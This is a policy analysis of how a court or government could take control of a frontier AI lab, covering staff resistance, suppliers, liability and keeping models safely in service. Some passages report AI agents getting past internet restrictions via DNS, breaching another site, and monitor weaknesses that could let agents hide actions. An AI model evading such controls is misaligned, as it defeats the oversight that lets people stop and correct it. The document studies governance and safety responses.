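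The takeover worked in Europe and South-East Asia, where the sites kept operating and the staff accepted the court's authority. It failed in China, where the local managers had the support of the shareholder, the courts and the government. Managers at an American lab are unlikely to have all three kinds of support at home, since a Californian company cannot ignore a valid Delaware judgment for long. The risk of defiance is greater at a foreign subsidiary or data centre if the host government opposes the takeover.

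### Arm China

Arm, a British company, designs the processors in most smartphones. In 2018 it sold 51 per cent of its Chinese business, Arm China, to local investors. In June 2020 Arm China's board voted 7–1 to dismiss its chief executive, Allen Wu, over alleged conflicts of interest, but he refused to leave.

Wu was the company's registered legal representative and held its seal, a stamp that makes documents binding in China, much as an authorised signature does elsewhere. Because he held both the position and the seal, the board could not easily register a successor. Wu kept running the business, and the company announced that he was still in charge. The board did not get its new managers registered with the Shenzhen authorities until April 2022, about 22 months after the vote.

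One man kept control of Arm China without a strike or mass resignation. He still held the company seal and was still named in the register, and banks, officials and customers relied on those. American companies don't depend on a seal, but someone at a lab controls the bank mandates and the administrator accounts for its computing. A controller who dismissed that person before securing the accounts would repeat the mistake made at Arm China.

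Arm China also kept selling Arm's designs throughout the dispute, and Arm still earned a large share of its revenue in China when it listed its shares in 2023. A long fight over who is in charge need not stop a company from serving its customers, as long as the staff keep working for one side or the other.

### Does control destroy what it seizes?

The blogger jhallard, a former employee of a frontier lab, argues in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that a government could take over a lab and still fail to get what it wanted. A determined government, jhallard assumes, will find the legal means. It can then replace the chief executive, but it "can't force a researcher to show up and sprint 80 hours a week".

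He reasons that labs have no reliable recipe for a better model, so they depend on the judgement of a fairly small number of researchers, and much of that judgement isn't written down. These researchers can easily leave for a competitor because California doesn't enforce non-compete agreements. Many are already rich and care more about the mission and the work than about another million dollars.

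He then imagines the government forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude without some of its refusals. The staff take twice as long as usual to deliver the new version, because they work fewer late nights and write memos to protect themselves. Three or four senior researchers leave within a month, and their colleagues inherit fragile systems they don't understand. Investors lose confidence, and the company can't pay for the computing it has ordered. The government rescues it in exchange for board seats and ends up controlling a lab that has fallen behind its rivals.

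The scenario is invented, as jhallard makes clear, but it is useful because it separates ways of refusing that call for different responses.

| What staff do | What the new board or a court can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Resign | Offer them reasons to stay; courts won't order people to keep working for an employer | OpenAI's staff threatened it |
| Stay but work slowly | Dismiss them, if anyone can tell | jhallard's scenario |
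| Stay and disobey | Dismissal, injunctions and penalties for contempt | Nexperia's Chinese unit, Arm China |
| Copy or delete model weights | Prosecution, possibly too late | None of the three cases |

The three cases support the first part of his argument, that legal control of the top does not guarantee control of the work. They give much weaker support to the second part, that taking control ruins the company. OpenAI's board gave in before anyone could find out whether it would. Nexperia suffered badly, but mainly because another government and a hostile owner held a plant it could not quickly replace, not because its engineers lost motivation. None of the cases offers evidence about a hidden slowdown by staff, which an outsider would struggle to measure.

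Some later events count against him. OpenAI lost Sutskever, Murati and several other research leaders during 2024 and kept releasing some of the world's most capable models. But those people left over many months, the remaining staff accepted their managers, and OpenAI could hire replacements.

His prediction about investors has also been partly tested. He expected a public confrontation with the executive branch, combined with senior departures, to frighten them. Anthropic had such a confrontation with the Pentagon, and its reported valuation still rose. But the government never took any control of Anthropic's board, so investors may have judged that the dispute threatened only the company's military business.

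The regulator's goal also matters. jhallard is writing about a government that needs a lab's best work for strategic purposes, so a slower lab would be a failure. An attorney general worried about AI agents escaping might accept slower work. A slowdown would still have drawbacks for him, because customers could leave, the Foundation's stake would lose value, and a less careful rival might take the lead.

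Some staff might support the controller. In 2023, OpenAI's employees were defending a popular chief executive against directors who had given almost no reasons for firing him. If a court had found that managers hid model escapes from the Safety and Security Committee, some researchers might welcome the controller. Former OpenAI employees have campaigned against the company's restructuring, but their views are a poor guide to those of current staff.

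### Running a model and building the next one

jhallard's argument is about staying at the frontier, and he thinks a government could get access to an existing model fairly easily. Keeping a finished model in service is a different job from training a better one. It needs people who manage servers, fix software faults, guard the weights and watch for misuse, and relatively few of them are the famous researchers whom rivals try to hire.

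There is good evidence that serving models can be separated from training them. Some developers publish their models' weights, and many hosting companies sell access to those models without having helped train them. Amazon and Microsoft serve other labs' models through their own clouds. ChatGPT also stayed largely available during OpenAI's five-day crisis, although that is too short a period to prove much.

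Running the service safely still depends partly on the people who trained the model. When somebody finds a new way around its safeguards, the lab may have to adjust the model itself, and those people will usually know best how. If a controller kept the service running but lost them, the product could become less safe each month. The controller might have to withdraw some features, which can at least be done without a research team.

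The other limit is how long the existing models stay competitive. jhallard calls an existing model a "depreciating asset" and expects it to fall behind other companies' best models within a quarter, and to risk falling behind what capable hobbyists can run at home within a year. If he is right, a receiver appointed for 180 days would be managing an outdated product by the end of the term. Business customers with long contracts would probably stay that long, but many others could switch at once. A takeover could therefore realistically rely on the existing models for some months, but a longer one would need the researchers' cooperation.

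### If AI does the research

jhallard himself gives the best reason to think his argument will weaken. Labs are trying to automate their own research and already use AI for much of their programming. As they succeed, fewer employees will be hard to replace, and decisions will concentrate among a few executives. He contrasts a lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers with one where 15 executives oversee largely automated work. Governments know how to put pressure on 15 executives.

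He thinks the most likely long-run outcome may be that the government waits until the staff lose their leverage. Nobody knows how soon that would happen, and he accepts that the last 50 people in the building might keep theirs indefinitely.

Waiting until staff are easy to replace makes some sense for a government that wants to use the technology. It makes much less sense for a regulator worried about safety, because that point would come at about the time when the systems were most capable and a mistake would do the most damage. Employees who can refuse an order also provide some protection against a controller who abuses his position, and a politically appointed controller could do far more harm with most of them gone.

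A controller whose research was mostly automated would also depend on systems that the previous managers had trained, and he would need someone he trusted to check the systems' work. In jhallard's scenario, Claude refuses some military requests because of how Anthropic trained it, and the government needs Anthropic's trainers to change that.

### Ways to reduce refusal

Some preparation could make refusal less likely, though nobody has tried any of it in a takeover of a lab.

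The simplest measure is retention pay, in which the new directors could promise key employees a bonus for staying until a fixed date. Paying 200 people $10 million each would cost $2 billion, less than the average monthly cost of the computing that Anthropic reportedly can't cancel. The operating company could pay the bonuses without help from the state.

Money would persuade some staff more than others, and jhallard believes that the researchers who matter most need it least. But the share sale put at risk in 2023 suggests that employees do care about protecting wealth they already expect, so promising to honour existing shares and planned sales might achieve more than a new bonus.

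Bonuses can also cause political trouble. In March 2009, six months after its rescue, the insurer AIG paid about $165 million to keep staff in the unit whose trades had nearly bankrupted it. Its chief executive said that unwinding the trades required people who understood them. The public was furious, and the House of Representatives voted to tax such bonuses at 90 per cent. An attorney general could expect a similar reaction if he accused a lab of endangering the public and his appointee then paid its engineers millions.

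There is better evidence for keeping the line managers. In February 2026, Nexperia's interim chief executive, chief operating officer and chief legal officer all stayed in post alongside Guido Dierick, the director the court had appointed (Nexperia, 2026). Staff outside China therefore dealt mostly with managers they already knew.

The controller needs managers who are willing to cooperate. OpenAI's board promoted an insider in 2023, and she joined the revolt against it within days. Managers of Nexperia's Chinese unit used their positions to cut it off from headquarters. Before the order takes effect, the controller should find out which senior people will work with them, though this is hard to do without warning the old board. The Dutch court had an advantage in the Nexperia case because senior insiders brought it.

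A narrow mandate should also help in principle, since employees have less to fear from a controller who can only oversee safety than from one who can reorganise the company, but the evidence is mixed. Karremans designed his Nexperia order to leave production alone, but China restricted exports four days later. Reuters reported that the Dutch government had taken control of Nexperia, and Karremans was still correcting that impression in November. Pennsylvania's freeze on the sale of Hershey Foods was also narrow and provoked no comparable reaction, but most of the workers had no reason to oppose it.

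The limits on a controller's power therefore have to be obvious to staff on the first day. A judge could publish the findings with the order and state plainly that pay, shares and ordinary research would continue. OpenAI's directors did almost none of this in 2023. WilmerHale noted that they acted without warning important stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond.

The last measure is an agreement with the lab's main cloud providers before any takeover. They could promise to keep serving the lab, to take instructions about its accounts from whomever the court appointed, and not to offer jobs to its whole staff while the court order lasted. The strongest argument for such an agreement is Microsoft's conduct in 2023, when its offer to hire OpenAI's staff gave angry employees another place to work.

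A rival's promise not to hire the lab's staff would be the hardest to get. An agreement between employers not to hire each other's staff can be a crime under American antitrust law, and California strongly protects people's freedom to change jobs. A short, court-ordered ban on recruiting the entire workforce might survive a legal challenge, but it would not bind other rivals, and individuals could still leave.

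The other two promises are more practical, and a state could seek them in the same settlement as a change-of-control clause. The providers would want something in return, because some of them are also the labs' investors. Microsoft, which also sells OpenAI's models, would probably ask for a say in which models the controller could withdraw. A regulator who agreed to that would give up part of the power they went to court to get.

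## What does a new board need in order to keep models running safely?

A new parent board would need a lab's passwords, engineers, servers and money, but it would hold almost none of these itself, because the operating company owns or employs most of them and cloud companies supply the rest. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 suggest that a new board could stop training for weeks while customers kept using released models. Keeping those models safe during a pause is harder, because filters and alarms only help if somebody knows when to act on them.

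### What keeps a model in service

When a user asks ChatGPT a question, software checks the account, screens the question, passes it to a copy of the model running on rented chips, and screens the answer. Engineers take turns being on call day and night in case a step fails. The table shows who holds each part at OpenAI and how a new Foundation board could reach it.

| What the service needs | Who holds it | How a new Foundation board could reach it |
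|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The operating company; Microsoft also serves OpenAI's models | Command, through new directors; Microsoft's service depends on its contract |
| Signing keys, which prove that software is genuine | The operating company's security staff | Command, through new directors |
| Administrator accounts | Individual employees | Command, through new directors, but an employee has to hand over access |
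| Chips and servers | CoreWeave, Microsoft and other suppliers | Depends on third parties |
| Software licences | Software companies | Depends on third parties |
| On-call engineers | The operating company employs them | Must ask; they can resign |
| Misuse filters and monitoring | The operating company | Command, through the SSC or new directors |
| Incident response | Safety, security and research teams | Command, through new directors, but the teams' judgement can't be ordered |
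| Cash | The operating company's bank accounts | Command, through new directors, once the bank accepts their signatures |

A new board most urgently needs control of the administrator accounts, because whoever controls them can lock everyone else out. In 2024 OpenAI described its research systems in *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*. They ran on Microsoft's cloud and used role-based access, according to Swipe Insight's *OpenAI Unveils Security Architecture for Frontier AI Model Training* (2024). Role-based access attaches permissions to a job rather than a person, so new directors can have them reassigned, but an existing administrator has to make the change.

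A controller should keep the existing administrators rather than collect all the passwords himself, and should require a second person's approval before anyone copies weights or deletes records. Every extra person with access to the weights gives a thief another way to steal them, and Anthropic has warned investors that outsiders could pressure its employees, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

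Misuse filters need constant attention too. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* says that when activity looks unsafe, the company may block the answer, send the question to a less capable model, or refer the case for enforcement, which combines automated and human review. Its newer Astra models also have monitors that check the model's reasoning and actions and stop tasks that look unauthorised. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that these checks will sometimes interrupt legitimate work. A new board would therefore face customer complaints on its first day, and would need staff who could tell false alarms from real ones before anyone loosened the filters.

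A takeover lasting a few months should not bankrupt a lab with as much cash as Anthropic, despite its large computing bills. The company agreed to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which it expected in December 2026, and to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Mowshowitz puts its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, well above the $518 billion in the Common Dreams piece, and its cash on hand at $131 billion. The real payments are uneven and there are wages to pay as well, but if the company spread $800 billion evenly over ten years, it would owe about $6.7 billion a month, and its cash would cover nearly 20 months of that without any revenue.

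### Would the suppliers stay?

The *Master Services Agreement* between OpenAI and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, names the customer as OpenAI OpCo, LLC, a company below the Foundation in the group. Replacing the Foundation's board would not change either party to the contract. The public copy omits confidential passages, so a regulator would want to subpoena the full version before going to court.

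CoreWeave's lenders would probably also want OpenAI to remain a customer. CoreWeave assigned part of the contract to a subsidiary that borrows money, according to a loan document reproduced by Boardroom Alpha, and the subsidiary could struggle to repay its loan if OpenAI stopped paying. The lenders might also resist if a controller wanted to change the contract, for example to pause payments while a training run was on hold.

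Microsoft and OpenAI published a summary of their own deal in October 2025, including OpenAI's promise to buy $250 billion of cloud services, but the summary did not mention a change of control. It is unclear whether the full agreement has such a clause, or whether Anthropic's contracts with Amazon and Google do. A controller would have to look for three kinds of wording:

- A clause about a transfer of shares should not apply if the Foundation keeps its shares and the court moves only the votes.
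- A clause about who has the power to choose the directors probably would apply.
- A clause about replacing most of the board would apply as soon as the controller did so, unless it made an exception for directors whom the old board had approved.

The third kind is common in corporate debt, and Delaware's Court of Chancery has limited how boards can use it. In *Kallick v. SandRidge Energy* (2013), an investor wanted to replace the directors of an oil company, and the directors warned that this could force the company to offer to buy back $4.3 billion of debt. They could have prevented that by approving the investor's candidates, but refused. The judge ruled that they had no good reason to refuse, since the candidates posed no serious threat to the company or its lenders. A state could ask for an order requiring a lab's outgoing directors to approve the new ones solely to avoid triggering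 such terms.

Losing even one large supplier could interrupt the service. Anthropic has warned that its other capacity might not make up for the loss of a big facility, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*. No stay like the one for banks would stop suppliers from ending their contracts, so a controller should call the main ones within hours of taking over to assure them that the lab will keep paying.

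### Staff on request: paragraph 13

Under paragraph 13 of OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General, the operating company must give the OpenAI Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge. These include employees, advanced research, AI models and the tools for using them. If the two sides disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. The operating company cannot end the arrangement without the Foundation's written consent.

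The details are in a Support and Services Agreement that OpenAI has not published. Not For Private Gain suggests there was a breach, but if the old board never asked for oversight staff, the company may not have broken any promise.

Whether a controller would inherit the right depends on the court order. A controller with all the powers of the Foundation's board would have the final word on what the Foundation needs. A receiver who held only the votes would not, and the old board could keep requesting engineers and insisting on its own view of how many it needed. The order should transfer this right along with the votes, or at least stop the old board from using it without the receiver's agreement.

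The right entitles the Foundation to services that support its mission. It probably does not extend to running the operating company, whose directors still manage the business. Paragraph 13 is about supplying people and tools to the Foundation, so it is unlikely to give the Foundation authority over the employees who remain at the company. A controller could still argue for more, since the two organisations have the same mission and keeping ChatGPT safe plainly serves it.

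It would be much more useful for finding out what is going on. A controller could ask for a dozen security engineers, access to the monitoring records and a version of each model to test. His claim to a copy of the weights would be weaker, because the parties must design access to research and intellectual property to preserve its value. If the company stalled, he could use the Class N stock to replace its directors instead of suing over the meaning of "reasonably".

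The borrowed engineers would still be the company's employees, with careers there to protect. The same problem affects legal advice, since the lawyer who signed the California memorandum for the Foundation was a deputy general counsel of OpenAI OpCo. A controller would need at least a lawyer and a few technical advisers whom the company had never employed, and would have to pay them from the Foundation's own money. Anthropic is not known to have any obligation to its trustees like the one in paragraph 13.

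### Serving, releasing and training

A board that wants to stop something dangerous must decide separately whether to keep serving the models customers already use, whether to release a new one, and whether to continue training. OpenAI separated these decisions twice in 2026.

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It reviewed each kind of work separately before letting that work resume. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for succeeding) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI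 says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

OpenAI held back its largest training run until 28 August, then restarted it before releasing Astra, which it was still preparing to release on 1 September. A controller could instead release a finished, well-tested model to bring in revenue while keeping training of the next one on hold. The SSC's power to halt releases would cover the decision to release a model more clearly than the decision to pause training.

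The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. An agent in a training run used the Domain Name System, the internet's address book, to get past OpenAI's internet restrictions and send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)", as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Inference means running a trained model to get answers.

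That wording could include customers' use, but OpenAI apparently meant its own use. The pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days. On 23 October, the company announced that it had resumed training and "internal inference", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI did not announce that it had withdrawn any released product in either pause.

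These pauses are good evidence that a lab can stop its most dangerous research without closing its service. They are weaker evidence about what would happen in a takeover, because OpenAI's own managers chose what to stop and their staff cooperated. The pauses were also short, and nobody has tried holding back a leading lab's training for six months, though OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

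In September, OpenAI's monitoring detected a problem quickly, but the company was slow to decide what to do about it. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that monitoring caught the agent about 15 minutes after it reached the chatbot, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. The run did not stop automatically as expected and continued for about two and a half hours. Business Standard reported that the failure to stop automatically caused confusion about whether anyone should stop the run.

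A month earlier, OpenAI had described a rule for its most serious alerts. The safety, security and research teams were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. It is unclear whether the September alert was in that category, because OpenAI later found that its monitors had rated the severity of some similar cases too low. Either way, a new board that inherited the software and the written rule could have had the same delay.

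OpenAI's responders had misjudged an earlier warning too. On 27 June they linked suspicious activity to the tests that later led to the Hugging Face breach, but advised that stopping the tests "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. In its report on the breach, OpenAI accepted that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. On incident response, a controller should therefore first ask who may stop a run without anyone else's approval.

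He would also need an independent check on the repairs. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

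Monitoring also uses a lot of computing. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20 per cent to the cost of the inference it covers. A controller looking for savings should not cut monitoring, even if a supplier reduces the lab's computing capacity and customers complain about slow answers.

### Between full service and withdrawal

Researchers worked out many of the intermediate options before any lab had an incident like these. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes how a developer could restrict a model it had already released by blocking particular users, limiting how often people used the model, removing features, forbidding risky uses, or shutting the model down. The paper dates from the GPT-4 period, and labs have since adopted versions of several of these measures, but the list still gives a controller a useful set of options.

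Removing features would suit the 2026 incidents best. The breaches involved agents that could run code and reach other computers, so a controller worried about a released model could turn off those abilities and leave ordinary conversation available. This would barely affect customers who used the model to draft letters, but those who had built software around its agents could lose most of what they paid for.

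O'Brien and colleagues also proposed an approved list of customers who would keep their access when others lost it. In one of their hypothetical cases, a company limits use for everyone except customers such as emergency services and energy suppliers. Other important customers fall back on an older model or human operators. The list works only if the lab already knows who those customers are, which is harder when they use the model through another company's app. Anthropic apparently had no such list ready in June 2026, when it withdrew two models from everyone to comply with the limits on foreign access.

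The approved list can also fail. In a second hypothetical case, attackers are skilled enough to break into approved accounts, so the company removes the model completely. O'Brien and colleagues' final option includes destroying the model, which a temporary controller should never do without the judge's permission.

All these measures depend on the lab controlling access to its models, but Microsoft serves OpenAI's models on its own cloud, and Amazon and Google do the same with Anthropic's. That helps keep the service running if the lab's own systems fail, but a controller who withdrew a dangerous model would have to make sure the lab's partners withdrew it too.

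### What Lehman's London office lacked

Bank regulators require much of this preparation, partly because of what happened at Lehman Brothers. When the American investment bank failed on 15 September 2008, administrators from the accountancy firm PwC took over its main London company. They had full legal authority over the company but lacked much of what they needed to run it.

Lehman's London company had been sending its spare cash every night to its New York parent, which was now bankrupt. The London company also shared computer systems and records with other Lehman companies around the world. Within about a week, Barclays had bought the main American business, and Nomura had agreed to take on much of the European one, including many of its staff. The London company's administrators had to negotiate with the new owners for access to people and data, and some clients waited years to get their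 assets back.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published guidance on continuity in 2016. Britain's current rules took effect in January 2023. They require large banks to do three things that would be useful at a lab:

1. Map every critical service, showing which company provides it and which staff, systems and contracts it depends on.
2. Plan how to keep or replace the people in essential jobs.
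3. Write contracts so that suppliers cannot leave, or change their terms, merely because the authorities have taken over.

At a lab, the map would list each released model with its servers, keys, suppliers, filters and on-call team. It should also show which systems the monitors do not cover. OpenAI did not run its monitors of model reasoning on the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach, and a new board could easily have assumed that it did.

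A controller at OpenAI would start in a better position than Lehman's administrators, because the operating company would remain intact and keep its cash. Like them, though, the controller would have authority in one company while the systems and staff were in another. California and Delaware could ask for a service map in a settlement. The lab would have its own reason to keep the map current, because it would need the same information after a cyberattack.

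### When AI systems know how the lab works

Some of a lab's know-how is now in its AI models. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged, or accepted into working systems, in May. In September the company estimated that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The September figures are rough because Anthropic used its own models to produce them.

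OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, people still had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully. Neither company's figures show that it could do without its staff. People still choose most of the research, and the share of code written by AI doesn't measure how much of the judgement still comes from people.

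But AI could make a new board less dependent on reluctant staff. A model can read millions of lines of code and explain an unfamiliar system at any hour, even after the only engineer who understands it has resigned. Agents also tend to leave a fuller record of their work than people do, because the lab can save their instructions, attempts and results. OpenAI expects its models to "soon drive most security work".

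The drawback is that the board could find it harder to check what it had inherited. If one model wrote the code, a second reviewed it and a third monitored both, they might share a flaw that none of them reported. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that models used to build other models could pass on errors that are "difficult to detect or remediate", CBS News reported. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as putting this kind of self-improvement at the core of the company's business plan, so the problem is likely to grow.

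For the next year or so, AI is probably best used in a takeover to explain and test rather than to make decisions. A controller could use a competitor's model to check the lab's code, and have human experts review a sample of the results. But the controller would have to send sensitive code to the competitor or run the competitor's model on the lab's own servers, and the two companies might not agree to either.

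### An illustration: 72 hours at Larkfield

Larkfield is an invented lab that sells a chatbot and an agent that can browse the web and run code. It is also training a larger model. A charity controls the lab through special shares. A judge finds that the lab's managers hid from the charity's directors that there had been two escapes, and gives a controller all the directors' powers.

Larkfield's controller starts at 9 am on a Tuesday, when the engineers are at their desks, and appoints new directors to the operating company that morning. A Friday evening suits a bank takeover because the bank is closed for the weekend, but a chatbot runs continuously, and OpenAI's staff used the weekend after Altman's dismissal to organise.

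| Hours | What continues | What freezes | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | All released products, wages, supplier payments and the on-call rota | Deleting records, copying weights and changing administrator accounts | The controller, through the new directors; the head of security carries it out |
| 4–24 | All released products and safety research that needs no internet access | The large training run, tests with internet access and new releases | The new directors, after hearing from the head of research |
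| 24–48 | The chatbot; agents for a short list of hospitals, limited to their own systems | Web browsing and running code for all other customers | The controller and the head of safety together |
| 48–72 | The same restricted service, with small tests under outside observation | The large run and new releases, until outside evaluators report | The new directors; the judge for anything irreversible |

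Preserving the records comes first because engineers can destroy evidence without meaning to. In July, engineers at OpenAI rebuilt a crashed service and wiped the message board that its agents had been using. Larkfield's researchers save the training run's state before they pause it, so they can resume from the same point.

At hour 26, a monitor reports that an agent has used a password it found online to enter another company's website. The engineer on call stops the task at once. Under the controller's rules, anyone on the rota may stop a task or a training run without permission, but restarting it takes two people, one of whom must not work on the product. Larkfield might lose an hour's work to a false alarm, but that is better than leaving an agent running while people argue about who is in charge.

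The controller then checks how long the money will last. Larkfield has $2 billion in cash. Each month it spends $300 million on computing and $90 million on wages, and normally brings in $250 million in revenue. If revenue halves, it loses $265 million a month and can continue for about seven and a half months, which is longer than her 180-day term. But if a nervous supplier also demands a $1 billion deposit, the cash will last less than four months.

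Her plan depends most on the head of security, who controls the administrator accounts and knows which alarms to trust. If he resigns on Tuesday morning, a deputy can take over. If he refuses to hand over the accounts, she can ask the judge to hold him in contempt and ask the cloud suppliers to give the new directors access. The suppliers could take an hour or a week, depending on what proof of authority their contracts require, so she should have checked the contracts before Tuesday.

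## Who is answerable during a takeover, and how does it end?

A court-appointed controller of a parent board answers to the judge. The directors he appoints answer to the operating company, which has investors as well as a public purpose, so the controller and the directors could disagree about withdrawing a profitable model. Ending the arrangement can also be difficult. In September 2022 Germany took over the voting rights in two Russian-owned oil companies for a planned six months, and it still held them in late November 2026.

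### Revenue or safety

Suppose Larkfield's controller is two months into her 180-day term when outside evaluators report that the lab's best chatbot model helps amateurs break into computers. Withdrawing it would cost $50 million a month and, with revenue already halved, Larkfield's cash would run out about three weeks after her term ends.

What she should do depends partly on which office she holds.

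| Who decides | Main duty | What that suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver who holds only the charity's votes | To the court, and impartially to everyone with an interest in the property | Ask the judge, unless the order already puts safety first |
| Controller with all the charity directors' powers | To the charity's purpose | Use those powers to get the model withdrawn, if the purpose is public benefit |
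| New director of the operating company | To the company and its stockholders, balanced against its public purpose | Withdrawal is defensible; at OpenAI, only the mission counts on safety |
| Conservator under a statute | Whatever the statute provides | Under a law like the one for Fannie Mae, withdraw even if the owners lose money |

The receiver has the most awkward position, because a receiver's traditional job is to preserve property. If the order required her only to protect the value of the charity's shares, an investor could reasonably object to a decision that cost $50 million a month. She could ask the judge for instructions, which would protect her from blame but might take weeks. A better order would rank her duties at the start, as Germany did in 2022 when it put the security of the energy supply above the shareholders' private interests.

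Directors of a Delaware company owe their duties to the whole company, even when one stockholder chose them. A controller therefore cannot make a director vote to withdraw the model, but can replace one who refuses. Delaware law also protects the directors of a public benefit corporation when they balance profit against purpose, provided they are informed, have no personal interest in the decision and reach one that some sensible person might approve. That protection should cover withdrawing a model on the evaluators' advice. It would be riskier to rely on if the company were about to run out of money, because creditors of an insolvent company can sue its directors on the company's behalf.

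### Who pays if something goes wrong?

American courts faced this question when receivers ran railways. In *Barton v. Barbour* (1881), a passenger hurt in a derailment sued the receiver in charge of the line. The Supreme Court ruled that she first needed permission from the court that had appointed him. Congress removed that requirement in 1887 for claims about how a receiver runs a business, although state courts may still require permission to sue their own receivers. In *McNulta v. Lochridge* (1891), the Supreme Court ruled that a receiver pays such judgments from the property he holds as receiver, not from his own money.

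A receiver who held only the OpenAI Foundation's votes would not run the business. Somebody harmed by a model would sue the operating company, as they would today, and the company would pay from its cash or insurance. Investors would therefore bear the cost of mistakes made under a controller they had not chosen. The receiver would normally be immune while acting within the court's order.

Federal agencies have even stronger protection. In the 1980s, regulators pressed the directors of a Texas savings institution to resign, recommended their replacements and advised the new managers on daily business. The institution's largest shareholder, Thomas Gaubert, blamed the regulators for $100 million of losses. In *United States v. Gaubert* (1991), the Supreme Court rejected his negligence claim because the law bars such claims over official decisions that involve policy judgement, including day-to-day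 ones. California gives its officials a similar immunity.

A lab's investors would have a better chance with a claim for compensation under the Takings Clause, or with a contract claim like the one Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's shareholders won. They could also sue the new directors. Most large Delaware companies exempt their directors from damages for carelessness, but the law does not let them do so for disloyalty or bad faith. Many directors' insurance policies stop covering new decisions after a change of control, and some treat the appointment of a receiver as such a change. A controller should arrange new cover before approaching candidates, or the best of them may refuse.

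Making the controller personally liable for every bad outcome would be a mistake. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who has the authority to stop an AI system, warns that people with too much personal exposure choose whatever is easiest to defend. It proposes judging a decision by whether the person disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered warnings in writing. A controller who did all three could keep immunity even if the model later caused harm, while one who hid a warning could lose it.

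The lab or its parent would probably also have to pay the controller's costs. Germany's order makes the oil companies pay for their trusteeship, in advance if the trustee asks. TransPerfect's custodianship was expensive, so a judge would be wise to set a budget at the start.

### When the state is regulator, customer and owner

A government that controlled a lab's board would still regulate the lab and might also be one of its largest customers. If it owned shares as well, strict regulation would cost it money.

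*The Shareholder's Brake*, a newsletter article by Scenarica, makes this argument about OpenAI's reported offer of 5 per cent of its shares to the federal government. The stake was worth $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March 2026 valuation. If regulators delayed a model and the company's value fell by 10 per cent, the public would lose about $4.3 billion on paper. Whoever managed the stake would have a duty to point that out whenever officials discussed a delay. Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, similarly warned that a government might be less willing to enforce safety rules if doing so reduced the value of its own investment.

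Scenarica accepts that governments have owned banks and carmakers they also regulated, but argues that those arrangements mostly held up because a regulator and a shareholder both want a bank to be healthy. But a lab's regulator will sometimes want to hold back the product that its shareholder most wants to sell.

This is a good argument against public shareholding, but it is too pessimistic about regulators who are independent of the people managing the shares. In 2013 Britain's financial regulator fined the Royal Bank of Scotland £87.5 million for rigging interest rates, even though the government owned about 80 per cent of the bank. The regulator got its budget from a levy on financial firms and did not report to the officials who managed the stake. But the fine was small for a bank of that size, and the case gives little evidence of whether the regulator would have stopped the bank's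 most profitable business.

An independent trustee under court supervision avoids part of the problem. The state would own no shares and cast no votes, and the judge could choose someone who doesn't work for the government. The Department of War, which disagreed with Anthropic over two limits on Claude, would have no nominee on the board who could remove those limits.

California would still have one serious conflict of interest at OpenAI, because it is suing both the Foundation and the operating company. If a controller the state proposed took over the Foundation's votes, the directors he appointed would decide whether OpenAI settled and for how much. Investors would understandably suspect that any deal was too generous to the state. The judge could leave the lawsuit to directors who had nothing to do with the takeover, and approve any settlement only after hearing from the other stockholders.

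### Could a government misuse the board?

The worst abuse would be for a government to seize a lab in the name of safety and then use it for politics. Without any public order, new directors could choose a compliant chief executive, who could have the model trained to avoid a subject or drop a limit on military use from a contract. Users might notice that an answer had changed, but they could not easily tell why.

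Four safeguards would make this harder, though each has a weakness.

| Safeguard | How it could work at a lab | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow mandate | The controller may act on security, testing and releases, but not on political answers or limits on use | Somebody can present a political change as a safety measure |
| Published orders | Each instruction about a model's behaviour becomes public within a week, with the name of whoever gave it | A private telephone call leaves no order to publish |
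| Fixed term | Control ends after 180 days unless the judge extends it | Renewal can become routine |
| Judicial review | The company, its investors or its staff can challenge an instruction | The judge may rule too late, or Congress may have barred the challenge |

Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest ways to make such powers easier to check. Their rules are mainly for an outside supervisor at a lab that still has its own managers, but most would suit a controller too. They want every important decision to have a named owner, not a committee or a job title. They also want a date when the arrangement took effect, a number that someone else can verify, and a stop power that has been used or tested under independent observation.

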